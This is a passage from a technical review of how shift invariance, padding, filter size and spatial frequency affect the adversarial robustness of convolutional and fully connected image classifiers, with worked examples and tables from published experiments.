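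These experiments did not train fully connected and convolutional networks on the same images and compare their distances. The proofs for random networks cannot replace that comparison because they rely on weights that are independent of the images. Training makes the weights depend on the images, and the two architectures may learn to use different patterns.

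## Shift invariance: stable under translation, fragile under small changes

With the right design, a convolutional network gives exactly the same output wherever an object appears. Singla and colleagues argue that this shift invariance can bring the decision boundary closer to the images, so that a smaller perturbation can fool the network.

### Exact invariance and what breaks it

Let T_s be a circular shift, which moves an image x by s pixels and wraps pixels that leave one side around to the opposite side. A function f is shift equivariant if f(T_s x) = T_s f(x) for every shift s, and shift invariant if f(T_s x) = f(x) for every s.

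With a stride of one and circular padding, shifting the input moves the feature maps without changing their values, so global average pooling produces the same averages and the logits stay the same. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, stress that this invariance holds for every image, including images unlike any in the training set.

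A stride greater than one breaks the guarantee of shift invariance. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Max-pooling with a window of two and a stride of two turns it into (0, 1, 0, 1). If the signal moves by one step, the result is (1, 1, 1, 1). The average rises from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling doesn't remove the difference. If the signal moves by two steps, the result is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the average is 0.5 again.

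In general, invariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of the product of all the strides. The VGG network that Zhang trained on CIFAR-10 has five pooling layers with a stride of two, so this product is 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 images are also 32 pixels wide, so invariance is guaranteed only for shifts that return the original image. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large ImageNet network, at 60, which means only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts has that guarantee.

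Zero padding breaks exact shift invariance at the edges, although networks that use it often remain approximately invariant. A fully connected layer placed directly on the feature maps reduces invariance more, because it gives every position its own weights. The convolutional network that Forouzesh and colleagues compared with a fully connected one almost certainly has such a layer, so shift invariance is unlikely to explain its weak response to noise.

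### How often a small shift changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel and counted how often the predicted class changed. When they moved the window that crops the photograph, three networks from the PyTorch library changed their predictions for 6% to 7% of the images. When they shrank each photograph and moved it within a black background, the figure rose to between 18% and 20%, and a ResNet50 from another library reached 29%. The shifts were arbitrary, not chosen to cause errors, and too small for a viewer to notice.

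Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly cropped images had taught these networks to ignore small translations mainly for images resembling the training set. Photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it. The chance of a changed prediction was near zero for test images that followed this habit most closely, but approached 30% for the least typical images, even with the same cropping procedure as in training.

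Zhang measures shift consistency, the percentage of trials in which a network assigns two randomly shifted copies of an image to the same class. To raise it, he adds a blur inside max-pooling. The network takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then keeps every second value. In the earlier example, the two outputs become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which have the same average. The table gives his results with the widest blur he tested on each dataset.

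| Network and data | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, no shifts in training | 88.1% | 98.1% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, shifts in training | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |

Blurring made ResNet50 more stable under random noise as well as under shifts. In short sequences of the same image with changing Gaussian noise, the predicted class changed between 12.4% of neighbouring frame pairs, compared with 14.0% without blurring.

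Blurring does not restore exact invariance, because a ReLU can reintroduce the fine detail that the blur removed. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single 1 in a row of zeros. After blurring and keeping every second value, the signal is (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0), depending on where the 1 was. Both add up to 8. Setting every value of 5 or less to 0 then leaves a total of 0 in the first case and 6 in the second. In their tests on shrunken photographs, one-pixel shifts still changed the answers of networks with blurring about 15% of the time.

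Later designs achieve exact invariance, at least for circular shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was exactly invariant and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, at roughly 80%, but the method takes too much computation for large images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a subsampling method that preserves invariance to whole-pixel shifts without blurring. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) also changed the nonlinear layers, extending exact invariance to shifts by fractions of a pixel.

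When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and something new enters on the other, so the shift is not circular. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this kind of shift by moving 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel each. They measured how often a random shift left the predicted class unchanged, and how many images kept their class under every one-pixel shift.

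| Network | Accuracy | Same class after a random shift | Same class after every shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| Alias-free network | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The alias-free design was more stable than DINOv2, even though DINOv2 is a much larger network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. Shifman and Weiss's own remedy is crop selection, in which a fixed formula scores every possible crop of the image and the network classifies only the highest-scoring one. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually scores highest. The method needs no retraining, but here it lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

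Fully connected networks are far less stable under translation. Singla and colleagues measured the shift consistency of eight of them, with one to three hidden layers of 256 to 2,048 units, and found values between 16.0% and 20.7%. Independent random guesses among ten equally common classes would agree 10% of the time. Adding units or layers made no clear difference. The low values suggest that many of the shifts were large, so the results are not comparable with the one-pixel results on ImageNet. They support Zhang's remark that a fully connected network could learn to be convolutional but doesn't in practice.

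### A white dot and a black dot

Singla and colleagues use two images to show how shift invariance can make a network more sensitive to small changes. One has a single white dot on a grey background, and the other has a black dot in the same place. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the images are vectors x and −x, each of length 1, and the distance between them is 2.

A linear classifier computes the score w·x with a weight vector w of length 1 and compares it with a threshold. The margin is the gap between the scores of the two classes. If the classifier only has to separate these two images, putting all the weight on the pixel with the dot gives the largest margin. The scores are then 1 and −1, the margin is 2, and the boundary is at a distance of 1 from each image.

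Now suppose the classifier also has to be right about every circular shift of the two images. Over all d shifts of an image x, each pixel value visits each position once, so the average score is

$$\frac1d\sum_{s} w\cdot T_s x=\frac1d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

The lowest score among the white-dot images can't be above their average, and the highest score among the black-dot images can't be below theirs. The margin is therefore at most the difference between the two averages. The pixel values add up to 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black dot, which gives

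$$\text{margin}\;\le\;\frac{2}{d}\sum_i w_i\;\le\;\frac{2}{\sqrt d}$$

The last step holds because the entries of a unit weight vector sum to at most √d, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum equals √d only when every weight is 1/√d. These equal weights give all shifted copies of an image the same score, so they achieve the full margin of 2/√d.

A linear classifier that weights every pixel equally responds only to the mean brightness of the image. Singla and colleagues prove that, for any two classes, a linear classifier can separate all shifted copies only if every image in one class has a higher mean brightness than every image in the other, and that equal weights always give the widest margin.

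For 28 × 28 images, √d is 28, so requiring shift invariance reduces the distance from each image to the boundary from 1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. An attacker can then get the white-dot image misclassified by darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/784, or about 0.0013, which no viewer would notice. Without the invariance requirement, the attacker has to erase the dot. Under an l∞ limit, invariance reduces robustness even more, because the change needed per pixel falls from 1 to about 0.0013.

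The distance of 1/√d also equals ‖x‖/√d, the typical distance for a linear classifier with random weights. Training can normally increase this distance by aligning the weights with the image, which in this example raises it to ‖x‖. A shift-invariant linear classifier must give every position the same weight, so training can't increase its distance here.

### From linear classifiers to wide networks

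Real networks can learn curved boundaries, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But Singla and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ordinary networks on the two dots. The smallest perturbation that changed the prediction had a length close to 1 for a fully connected network and about 1/√d for a shift-invariant convolutional one.

The explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes infinitely wide networks. The kernel k(z, x) measures how much a training step on image x changes the output at another image z. After training, the output at z is a weighted sum of the kernel values between z and the training images. For the two dot images, x and −x, symmetry makes the weights equal and opposite, so the class of z depends on the sign of k(z, x) − k(z, −x).

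The nonlinear part of a fully connected network's kernel largely cancels in the subtraction, leaving 2 z·x. The boundary is therefore a plane perpendicular to x, at a distance of 1 from both images. The convolutional network's kernel compares every patch of z with every patch of x and averages the results. The same cancellation leaves a term proportional to the total brightness of z multiplied by the total brightness of x. The network therefore classifies z by its mean brightness, as the shift-invariant linear classifier does.

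The proof has several premises:

- The hidden layer is infinitely wide, and training fits the two images exactly under a squared-error loss.
- Both networks have two layers, ReLU units, normally distributed initial weights and no biases.
- The convolutional network uses a stride of one, circular padding and global average pooling.
- The training set consists of one image and its exact negative, and their total brightness is not zero.

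The last premise is the most restrictive. With most other pairs of training images, the nonlinear parts would not cancel and the boundary could curve. The experiments with ordinary networks show that the effect doesn't require infinite width, but they use the same two images.

A shift-invariant network can still keep its decision boundary well away from the images it classifies. Consider a network that distinguishes a white dot on a grey background from a black one. It has two filters that each cover one pixel, with weights 1 and −1, followed by ReLU units and global max-pooling. It compares the brightest and darkest pixels and outputs "white" if the brightest differs more from grey. This network is exactly shift invariant. The smallest perturbation that moves a white dot to the boundary halves the dot's brightness and makes another pixel equally dark. Its length is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about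 0.71. No shift-invariant classifier can keep both the white-dot and black-dot images farther than that from the boundary, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only √2 apart.

If we replace the maximum with an average, the same two filters add up all the pixel values and the distance drops to 0.036. Invariance alone therefore accounts for the drop from 1 to 0.71. The further drop from 0.71 to 0.036 comes from relying on mean brightness, which global average pooling encourages.

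### Changing only the padding

Singla and colleagues tested the effect on real images by varying the degree of invariance within one architecture. On MNIST, they trained networks with a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the 28 × 28 image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is a fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding lets the filters slide across the image without changing the number of filter weights.

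| Padding in pixels | Shift consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1% |
| 4 | 18.1% |
| 8 | 15.1% |
| 12 | 21.7% |
| 16 | 29.8% |
| 20 | 38.4% |
| 24 | 71.5% |
| 28 | 97.8% |

With a padding of 27, the network would apply every filter exactly once at each position and be fully invariant. With a padding of 28, it applies the filters twice at one row and one column of positions, which may be why the consistency is slightly below 100%.

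The networks with more padding had lower robust accuracy under both l2 and l∞ PGD attacks. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two different designs, because the filters, the dataset and the number of weights stay the same. But padding changes more than invariance. With a padding of 28, the network averages each filter's response over 841 positions instead of using a single response, and at most of those positions the filter covers a digit that wraps around the edge. A network that took the maximum over positions would be just as invariant, and the two-dot example suggests it might lose less robustness.

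Singla and colleagues also compared different architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the less shift-invariant networks were again generally more robust to small adversarial changes.

### When invariance makes a network more robust

Singla and colleagues then built two datasets for which invariance should do no harm. Each signal has 2,000 values, and each class contains n signals that are perpendicular to one another. The first dataset uses random vectors. The second uses sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table shows the average l2 length of the smallest perturbation that fooled each network.

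| Signals and network | 50 per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The fully connected network is 2.5 to 3.4 times as robust as the convolutional one on the random vectors, but the convolutional network is two to three times as robust on the waves.

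A shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine with the same frequency, so shifting adds no new directions to a class, and every combination of odd waves remains perpendicular to every combination of even waves. But shifting a single random vector adds so many new directions that combinations of the shifted copies can reproduce any signal, including those of the other class.

The theorem about mean brightness can't explain the result for waves. Every wave has a mean of zero, so no linear classifier can separate the classes across all shifts. The convolutional network must use something nonlinear, perhaps the amount of energy at odd frequencies, which stays the same when the signal shifts.

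In another experiment, Singla and colleagues varied the distance between the classes separately from the number of directions. They added a component of size p to every signal, in a different direction for each class, and trained only fully connected networks. With p = 0, the average distance fell from 0.106 for 50 signals per class to 0.060 for 200. With p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170. Additional directions therefore reduce the average distance only slightly if the classes are far enough apart.

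A calculation supports this interpretation. If the random vectors have length 1, the average of n perpendicular signals has length 1/√n. The averages of the two classes are √(2/n) apart, which is the widest possible linear margin. Half of this margin is 0.100 for 50 signals, 0.071 for 100 and 0.050 for 200. The fully connected networks in the table had distances of 0.113, 0.083 and 0.060, which are close to these values and shrink at nearly the same rate.

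These results suggest that shift invariance reduces robustness only when the shifted data lie closer to the other class. This closeness must include combinations of shifted copies, not just single copies. Any two shifted random vectors from different classes are still at least about 1.3 apart, compared with 1.41 before shifting, yet the convolutional network's distance to the boundary is much smaller. Singla and colleagues tentatively propose that shifts add dimensions and thereby reduce the margin. Photographs probably resemble the random vectors more than the waves, because a photograph contains nearly all frequencies. However, most of its energy is at low frequencies, so shift invariance could reduce robustness less for photographs than for random vectors.

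### Do rotation and scale symmetry help?

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*. They report that adding rotation- and scale-equivariant layers makes convolutional networks harder to fool, even without adversarial training (training on attacked images). A rotation-equivariant layer applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. A scale-equivariant layer applies the same filters to several enlarged or reduced copies of the image.

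| | Singla and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Circular shifts | Quarter turns and changes of scale |
| Baseline | Fully connected or less shift-invariant network | Ordinary convolutional network |
| Attacks | PGD under l2 and l∞ limits | Fast gradient sign method and PGD |
| Effect of more symmetry | Usually less robust | Usually more robust |

The two findings can both be true because they concern different symmetries and different baselines. Wang and colleagues start from a network that already shares its weights across positions, so their experiments can't show whether that sharing did any harm.

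The reported gains on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, are large. Under PGD with ε = 0.01, an ordinary network classified 2.5% of the images correctly. Accuracy was 24.7% with an added rotation branch, 21.3% with a scale branch, and 29.6% with both. These comparisons isolate the effect of symmetry less cleanly than the padding experiment, because each branch also adds features. A control network with extra ordinary branches would show how much of the gain comes from the symmetry.

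On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network with rotation-equivariant convolutions throughout kept 52.4% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.03, compared with 54.0% for an ordinary network with adversarial training. At ε = 0.10, the equivariant network's accuracy fell to 12.5%. Using four filter orientations may improve robustness nearly as much as adversarial training, which would be remarkable, or PGD may have missed many of the perturbations that would fool the equivariant network, since accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Tests with more steps, more random starts and attacks that don't rely on gradients could help distinguish between these explanations.

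The gains also depend on the images. Wang and colleagues repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and other defects. At ε = 0.01, the ordinary network, which has no added symmetry, averaged 7.3%, and the network with a rotation branch averaged 13.6%. The network with both branches averaged 3.0%, although it had performed best on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images.

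Their theory does not explain a larger distance to the boundary. One theorem shows that the gradient of the logit gap has the same length at an image and at its rotated copies. This makes the copies equally robust to first order, but they could all be fragile. The shift-invariant classifier for the two dots also has a gradient of the same length at every shifted copy, and each copy is only 0.036 from the boundary.

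According to another theorem, the gradient changes less when the image moves along its set of rotated copies than when it moves away from them. But with quarter turns, the set is four separate images, so a small perturbation can't move the image from one to another. Wang and colleagues note that equivariant networks are still vulnerable to perturbations that point away from the set.

Earlier evidence on rotations suggests the opposite. According to Singla and colleagues, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) found in *Invariance vs robustness of neural networks* that training on rotated images made both ordinary and rotation-equivariant convolutional networks more rotation invariant but easier to fool. That study increased invariance through the training data, while Wang and colleagues changed the layers, so the results don't directly contradict each other. If the lesson from the synthetic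 signals carries over to rotations, the effect should also depend on the dataset. Rotating handwritten digits brings some classes closer together, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, but rotating an aeroplane doesn't make it look more like a cat.

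## Local filters and sensitivity to fine patterns

Two networks can have gradients of the same length and still be sensitive to different patterns. Faint stripes across an image might change one network's answer but not the other's. Convolutional networks are often very sensitive to such regular patterns, and their small filters may partly explain why.

### Spatial frequency

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how often it repeats over a given distance. Fine stripes have a higher spatial frequency than broad bands. The finest pattern that a row of pixels can show alternates between light and dark at every pixel.

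The row of pixel values (3, 1, 3, 1) is the sum of a constant row, (2, 2, 2, 2), and the finest pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1). Blurring can remove the fine pattern and leave the constant. The Fourier transform similarly splits any image into waves of different frequencies and directions. A wave's energy is the square of its strength. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so most of the photograph's energy is at low frequencies, while random noise has about the same energy at every frequency.

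A gradient has one entry per input value, so we can split it into waves too. Suppose the gradient of a logit has length 4 and the image has 3,072 values. If all waves contribute equally to the gradient, adding any wave of length 1 to the image changes the logit by about 4/√3,072, or 0.07. If the gradient consists of a single wave, adding that wave at length 1 changes the logit by 4. The typical response to random noise and the response to the worst perturbation are the same in both cases, so measuring them can't distinguish the two.

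### Single waves that fool a network on many images

In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) argue that convolutional networks should be sensitive to single waves. With circular padding and a stride of one, each convolution only strengthens or weakens a wave. The input that a stack of convolutions without nonlinear functions amplifies most is therefore a single wave, with a suitable strength in each colour channel. Skip connections and normalization layers don't change this. With a larger stride, the most amplified input may have to be a mixture of a few waves that look alike after subsampling. For instance, keeping every second value turns both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 1).

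The argument is limited because ReLU units mix the waves and because the result concerns the feature maps rather than the logits. The final fully connected layer can give each logit a gradient with any pattern. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore had to test whether waves also change the predicted class.

Their attack adds the same wave to every image. The attacker needs to choose only the wave's frequency, which is set by two whole numbers, and needs to see only the predicted classes. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed when each input value could change by at most 10/255 of its range.

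| Network | CIFAR-10, random noise | CIFAR-10, one wave | CIFAR-100, random noise | CIFAR-100, one wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5.0 | 63.3 | 13.0 | 83.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 8.1 | 82.3 | 26.4 | 93.7 |
| VGG | 6.8 | 72.2 | 25.9 | 95.8 |
| DenseNet | 5.4 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 72.3 |

If the noise was uniform within the limit, a wave with the same limit is only about 1.2 times as large. On ImageNet, a single wave changed 35% to 50% of the predictions of four networks, compared with 8% to 12% for noise. On MNIST, however, waves had almost no effect on three of the four networks.

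Tsuzuku and Sato also tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units. They found that on most datasets it was not especially sensitive to any particular frequency. They take this as evidence that the weakness comes from the convolutional architecture rather than from the images.

This result does not show that the fully connected network was harder to fool in general. The experiment searched only for waves that work on many images, but the network could be most sensitive to irregular patterns or to patterns that differ from image to image. A tiny change tailored to one image might still fool it.

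The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to waves of low and middle frequency and fairly robust to those of high frequency. The frequencies to which a network was sensitive varied with the dataset and the architecture, and perturbations from the fast gradient sign method were concentrated at those frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato call it a myth that adversarial perturbations tend to have high frequencies.

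### Gabor noise

Gabor noise is a random striped texture made by scattering copies of a small patch of stripes, which fade towards the patch's edges, at random points across an image. Many filters in trained convolutional networks look like these patches, so Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, suspected that the networks would respond strongly to the noise.

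The experiment added each of 1,000 random Gabor patterns to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 12/256 of its range. It used 1,000 patterns of ordinary random noise for comparison. The table shows the percentage of predictions that the median pattern of each type changed.

| Network | Random noise | Gabor noise |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 13.2 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8 | 46.8 |
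| VGG-19 | 21.0 | 55.5 |

The ordinary noise changed every value by the maximum allowed amount, so it was at least as large overall as the Gabor noise, and the larger effect of Gabor noise must come from its structure. The effect varied greatly between images. For VGG-19, at least 60% of the Gabor patterns changed the predicted class for half of the images, but at most 18% did so for a quarter of them.

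ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to ordinary noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise. Which network is more sensitive can therefore depend on the type of random perturbation, even under the same l∞ limit. Co and colleagues did not test a fully connected network, so their results don't show whether convolution causes the sensitivity to Gabor noise.

### Why convolution favours a few frequencies

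In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied networks without nonlinear functions. Such a network computes a weighted sum β·x, however many layers it has. Fully connected networks and convolutional networks with filters as wide as the input can both produce any weight vector β. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples, many different vectors β do so. Gunasekar and colleagues worked out which one training approaches.

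For a fully connected network of any depth, it is the β with the smallest l2 norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a network with one full-width convolutional layer and a fully connected output, it is the β that meets the same condition with the smallest value of

$$\|\hat\beta\|_1=\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|$$

where β̂_k is the strength of wave k in β. Minimizing such a sum tends to set many terms to zero, so the solution uses only a few frequencies. This is called sparsity.

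The difference comes from how the layers combine, because training on such data tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights over all layers. In the convolutional network, each β̂_k is the product of one number from the filter and one from the output layer. The sum of their squares is smallest when both numbers have size √|β̂_k|, which gives 2|β̂_k|. Adding this up over all the waves gives twice the sum above. In a fully connected network with two layers, the smallest total is 2‖β‖₂, which depends only on the length of β and not on its frequencies. With more convolutional layers, the smallest total for sparse solutions is even lower relative to that for other solutions, although the theorem then guarantees only a stationary point, not the minimum.

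Suppose one class contains the earlier row (3, 1, 3, 1) and the other contains its negative. When the row is written as a sum of waves with norm 1, the constant wave has strength 4 and the alternating wave has strength 2. The fully connected network uses both waves in proportion to their strength, while the convolutional network uses only the constant one. The table shows how large a perturbation must be to reach each network's decision boundary.

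| Perturbation | Fully connected | Full-width convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction, l2 length | 4.47 | 4 |
| Constant wave alone, l2 length | 5 | 4 |
| Any mixture of waves, strength of the strongest | 3.33 | 4 |

When the l2 norm of the input change is limited, the fully connected network is harder to fool, both in the worst direction and with a single wave. The worst-direction result holds whenever the theorem applies, because the fully connected network then learns the β with the smallest l2 norm, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. But if the attacker can add all the waves at once, each up to a fixed strength, the convolutional network is harder to fool. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the choice of architecture affects robustness even in linear models.

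The theorem assumes a single output, one filter per layer, circular padding and an exponential loss. It also assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that β converges to a fixed direction. Gunasekar and colleagues expect ordinary convolutional networks to have a related but not identical bias, and note that narrower filters can change the bias.

### Do small filters lead to high frequencies?

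The frequencies a network uses depend on more than sparsity. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) that training with small, shared filters leads a network to rely on high frequencies, the fine patterns in images, and that adversarial perturbations exploit those patterns.

The argument rests on the uncertainty principle, by which a signal confined to a few positions cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. A full-width filter can be a pure wave and respond to only one frequency. For a filter with three weights, *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the response as a constant plus one cosine and one sine of the frequency, which cannot change sharply between neighbouring frequencies. This also explains why Tsuzuku and Sato found that 3 × 3 filters trained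 to respond to one wave responded to similar waves as well.

The uncertainty principle implies that a small filter must respond to a wide range of frequencies, but not that it favours high ones. The filter (1, −2, 1) responds most to an alternating signal, while (1, 2, 1) is just as narrow and responds most to a constant one. A filter with a single weight responds equally to all frequencies. Narrowing a filter to one weight therefore increases its relative response to high frequencies if the wider filter favoured low ones, and decreases it if the wider filter favoured high ones.

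The argument has another gap in going from one filter to a whole network. Ortega Caro and colleagues claim that the share of low frequencies in β is at most the product of the filters' shares, so more layers should reduce it. On a ring of eight pixels, the filter (1, 2, 1) has 82% of its energy in the constant signal and the longest wave. Applying it twice is the same as applying (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), which has 94% of its energy there, although their inequality would allow at most 67%. A correct version limits the absolute size of the low-frequency part instead of its share, but a smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the part itself becomes smaller.

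Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated the effect of filter width in linear networks with one convolutional layer and a full-width output layer. A filter with one weight gives the same preference for a small l2 norm as a fully connected network. With two weights and d input values, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces β is

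$$2\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\;\sum_{k}\frac{|\hat\beta_k|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi k/d)}}$$

A positive α lowers the penalty on low frequencies, and a negative α lowers the penalty on high frequencies by the same amount. Since the formula uses whichever α gives the lowest total penalty, it treats low and high frequencies symmetrically. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a result for training on a single example, where the solution favours either low or high frequencies depending on the example. In these networks, any bias toward high frequencies has to come from the data.

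### Testing the small-filter account

Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiments support their claim better than the proof does. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: fully connected, convolutional with full-width filters, convolutional with small filters, and locally connected (equally small filters without weight sharing). They trained each kind with one or three hidden layers, and with or without ReLU units. They then computed the frequencies of each network's gradients and PGD perturbations.

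The small-filter networks, especially the deeper ones, had more energy at high frequencies. Full-width filters gave the sparsest spectra, as the linear theory predicts. The share of high frequencies in the weights fell as the filter width increased from 3 to 32 pixels. During the training of a ResNet18, the perturbations moved from low to high frequencies and became smaller.

For linear networks with one hidden layer, the paper also gives the l2 norm of the gradient's wave strengths, which measures how strong the gradient is, and their l1 norm, which is higher when the energy is spread over more waves:

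| Network | l2 norm | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 547 | 2,232 |
| Full-width convolutional | 545 | 1,598 |
| Small-filter convolutional | 501 | 2,623 |

The three networks' gradients are about equally strong but contain different patterns. The small-filter network has the least sparse gradient. This fits the uncertainty principle but shows that the preference for a few frequencies does not extend to small filters. All three networks classified only about 41% of the test images correctly, so they probably don't meet the theorem's requirement that they separate the training images.

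In the clearest test, the researchers gave each class its own faint random pattern, confined to a band of frequencies, and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that can detect the pattern can classify the images almost perfectly. The table shows the test accuracy of networks without nonlinear functions.

| Network | High-frequency signal, one hidden layer | Medium-frequency signal, three hidden layers | High-frequency signal, three hidden layers |
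|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.4% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolutional | 41.4% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 46.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small-filter convolutional | 53.6% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

Linear networks of these kinds reach about 40% to 42% without any signal. The fully connected network therefore barely used the high-frequency signal, although it could have computed the same function as the small-filter network.

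The difference may reflect how quickly the networks learn rather than their final preference, because the researchers trained them for a limited number of passes through the data and adjusted the learning rate mainly to avoid failed runs. All the networks reached nearly 100% with a low-frequency signal, but that signal was 1,000 times as strong as the high-frequency one, so only comparisons within the same frequency band are fair.

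The effect seems to depend on weight sharing as well as small filters. The locally connected network with three hidden layers, which has small filters without weight sharing, reached only 54.7%. Sharing may help because each filter learns from every position in the image at once, so it could detect a pattern too faint to learn at any single position.

The effect also depends on the images. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the architectures on MNIST, which they attribute to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), reports that Fashion-MNIST, like MNIST, differs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. If the uncertainty principle were the whole explanation, filters of the same width should show the effect on every dataset. The local-filter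 explanation also can't easily account for Singla and colleagues' finding that fully connected networks are more robust on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where it predicts little or no effect.

Using larger filters or no convolutions shifts the perturbations to lower frequencies but doesn't make the network robust. PGD with an l∞ limit of 8/255 fooled every type of network that Ortega Caro and colleagues tested on at least 99.7% of the CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that the architecture changes the frequencies but not the overall susceptibility. However, an attack that nearly always succeeds can't reveal differences in susceptibility between networks. One network might fail at 1/255 and another only at 6/255, and the attack would succeed on both at 8/255.

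### Evidence from other networks and datasets

More recent experiments compare convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked both kinds of network and then removed the high frequencies from the attacked images. When only low frequencies remained, convolutional networks classified attacked and clean images about equally well. As the researchers restored higher frequencies, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. In the transformers, the low and middle frequencies of the perturbation already lowered accuracy. Without filtering, both kinds of network fell to 0% accuracy. Caro and colleagues likewise found that perturbations had higher frequencies for convolutional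 networks than for transformers trained on ImageNet.

Other studies give the dataset a larger role. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, report large differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on datasets derived from ImageNet, and conclude that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that both low- and high-frequency perturbations are effective on CIFAR-10, while mainly low-frequency ones are effective on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Chen and colleagues, however, found that the damage to convolutional networks came from middle and high frequencies on Tiny ImageNet too. The two studies used different tests, and the frequencies at which an attack is strongest may depend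 on the test.

The training method can change the frequency content of a network's filters without changing their size. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that the filters of a ResNet-18 gained high-frequency energy during training on CIFAR-10, and that a penalty on large weights reduced this growth about threefold. The penalty made the network better at classifying low-resolution images but more vulnerable to Gaussian noise. Less high-frequency energy in the filters therefore doesn't guarantee a weaker response to noise.

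Some of this literature uses "frequency" to mean how rapidly the output changes as the pixel values change, not how fine the stripes in an image are. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) uses this sense when it explains that convolutional networks learn high-frequency patterns more easily if the patterns involve only nearby pixels, while for fully connected networks the distance between pixels makes no difference. The result supports a link between local filters and sensitivity to local detail, but it is not evidence about spatial frequency.

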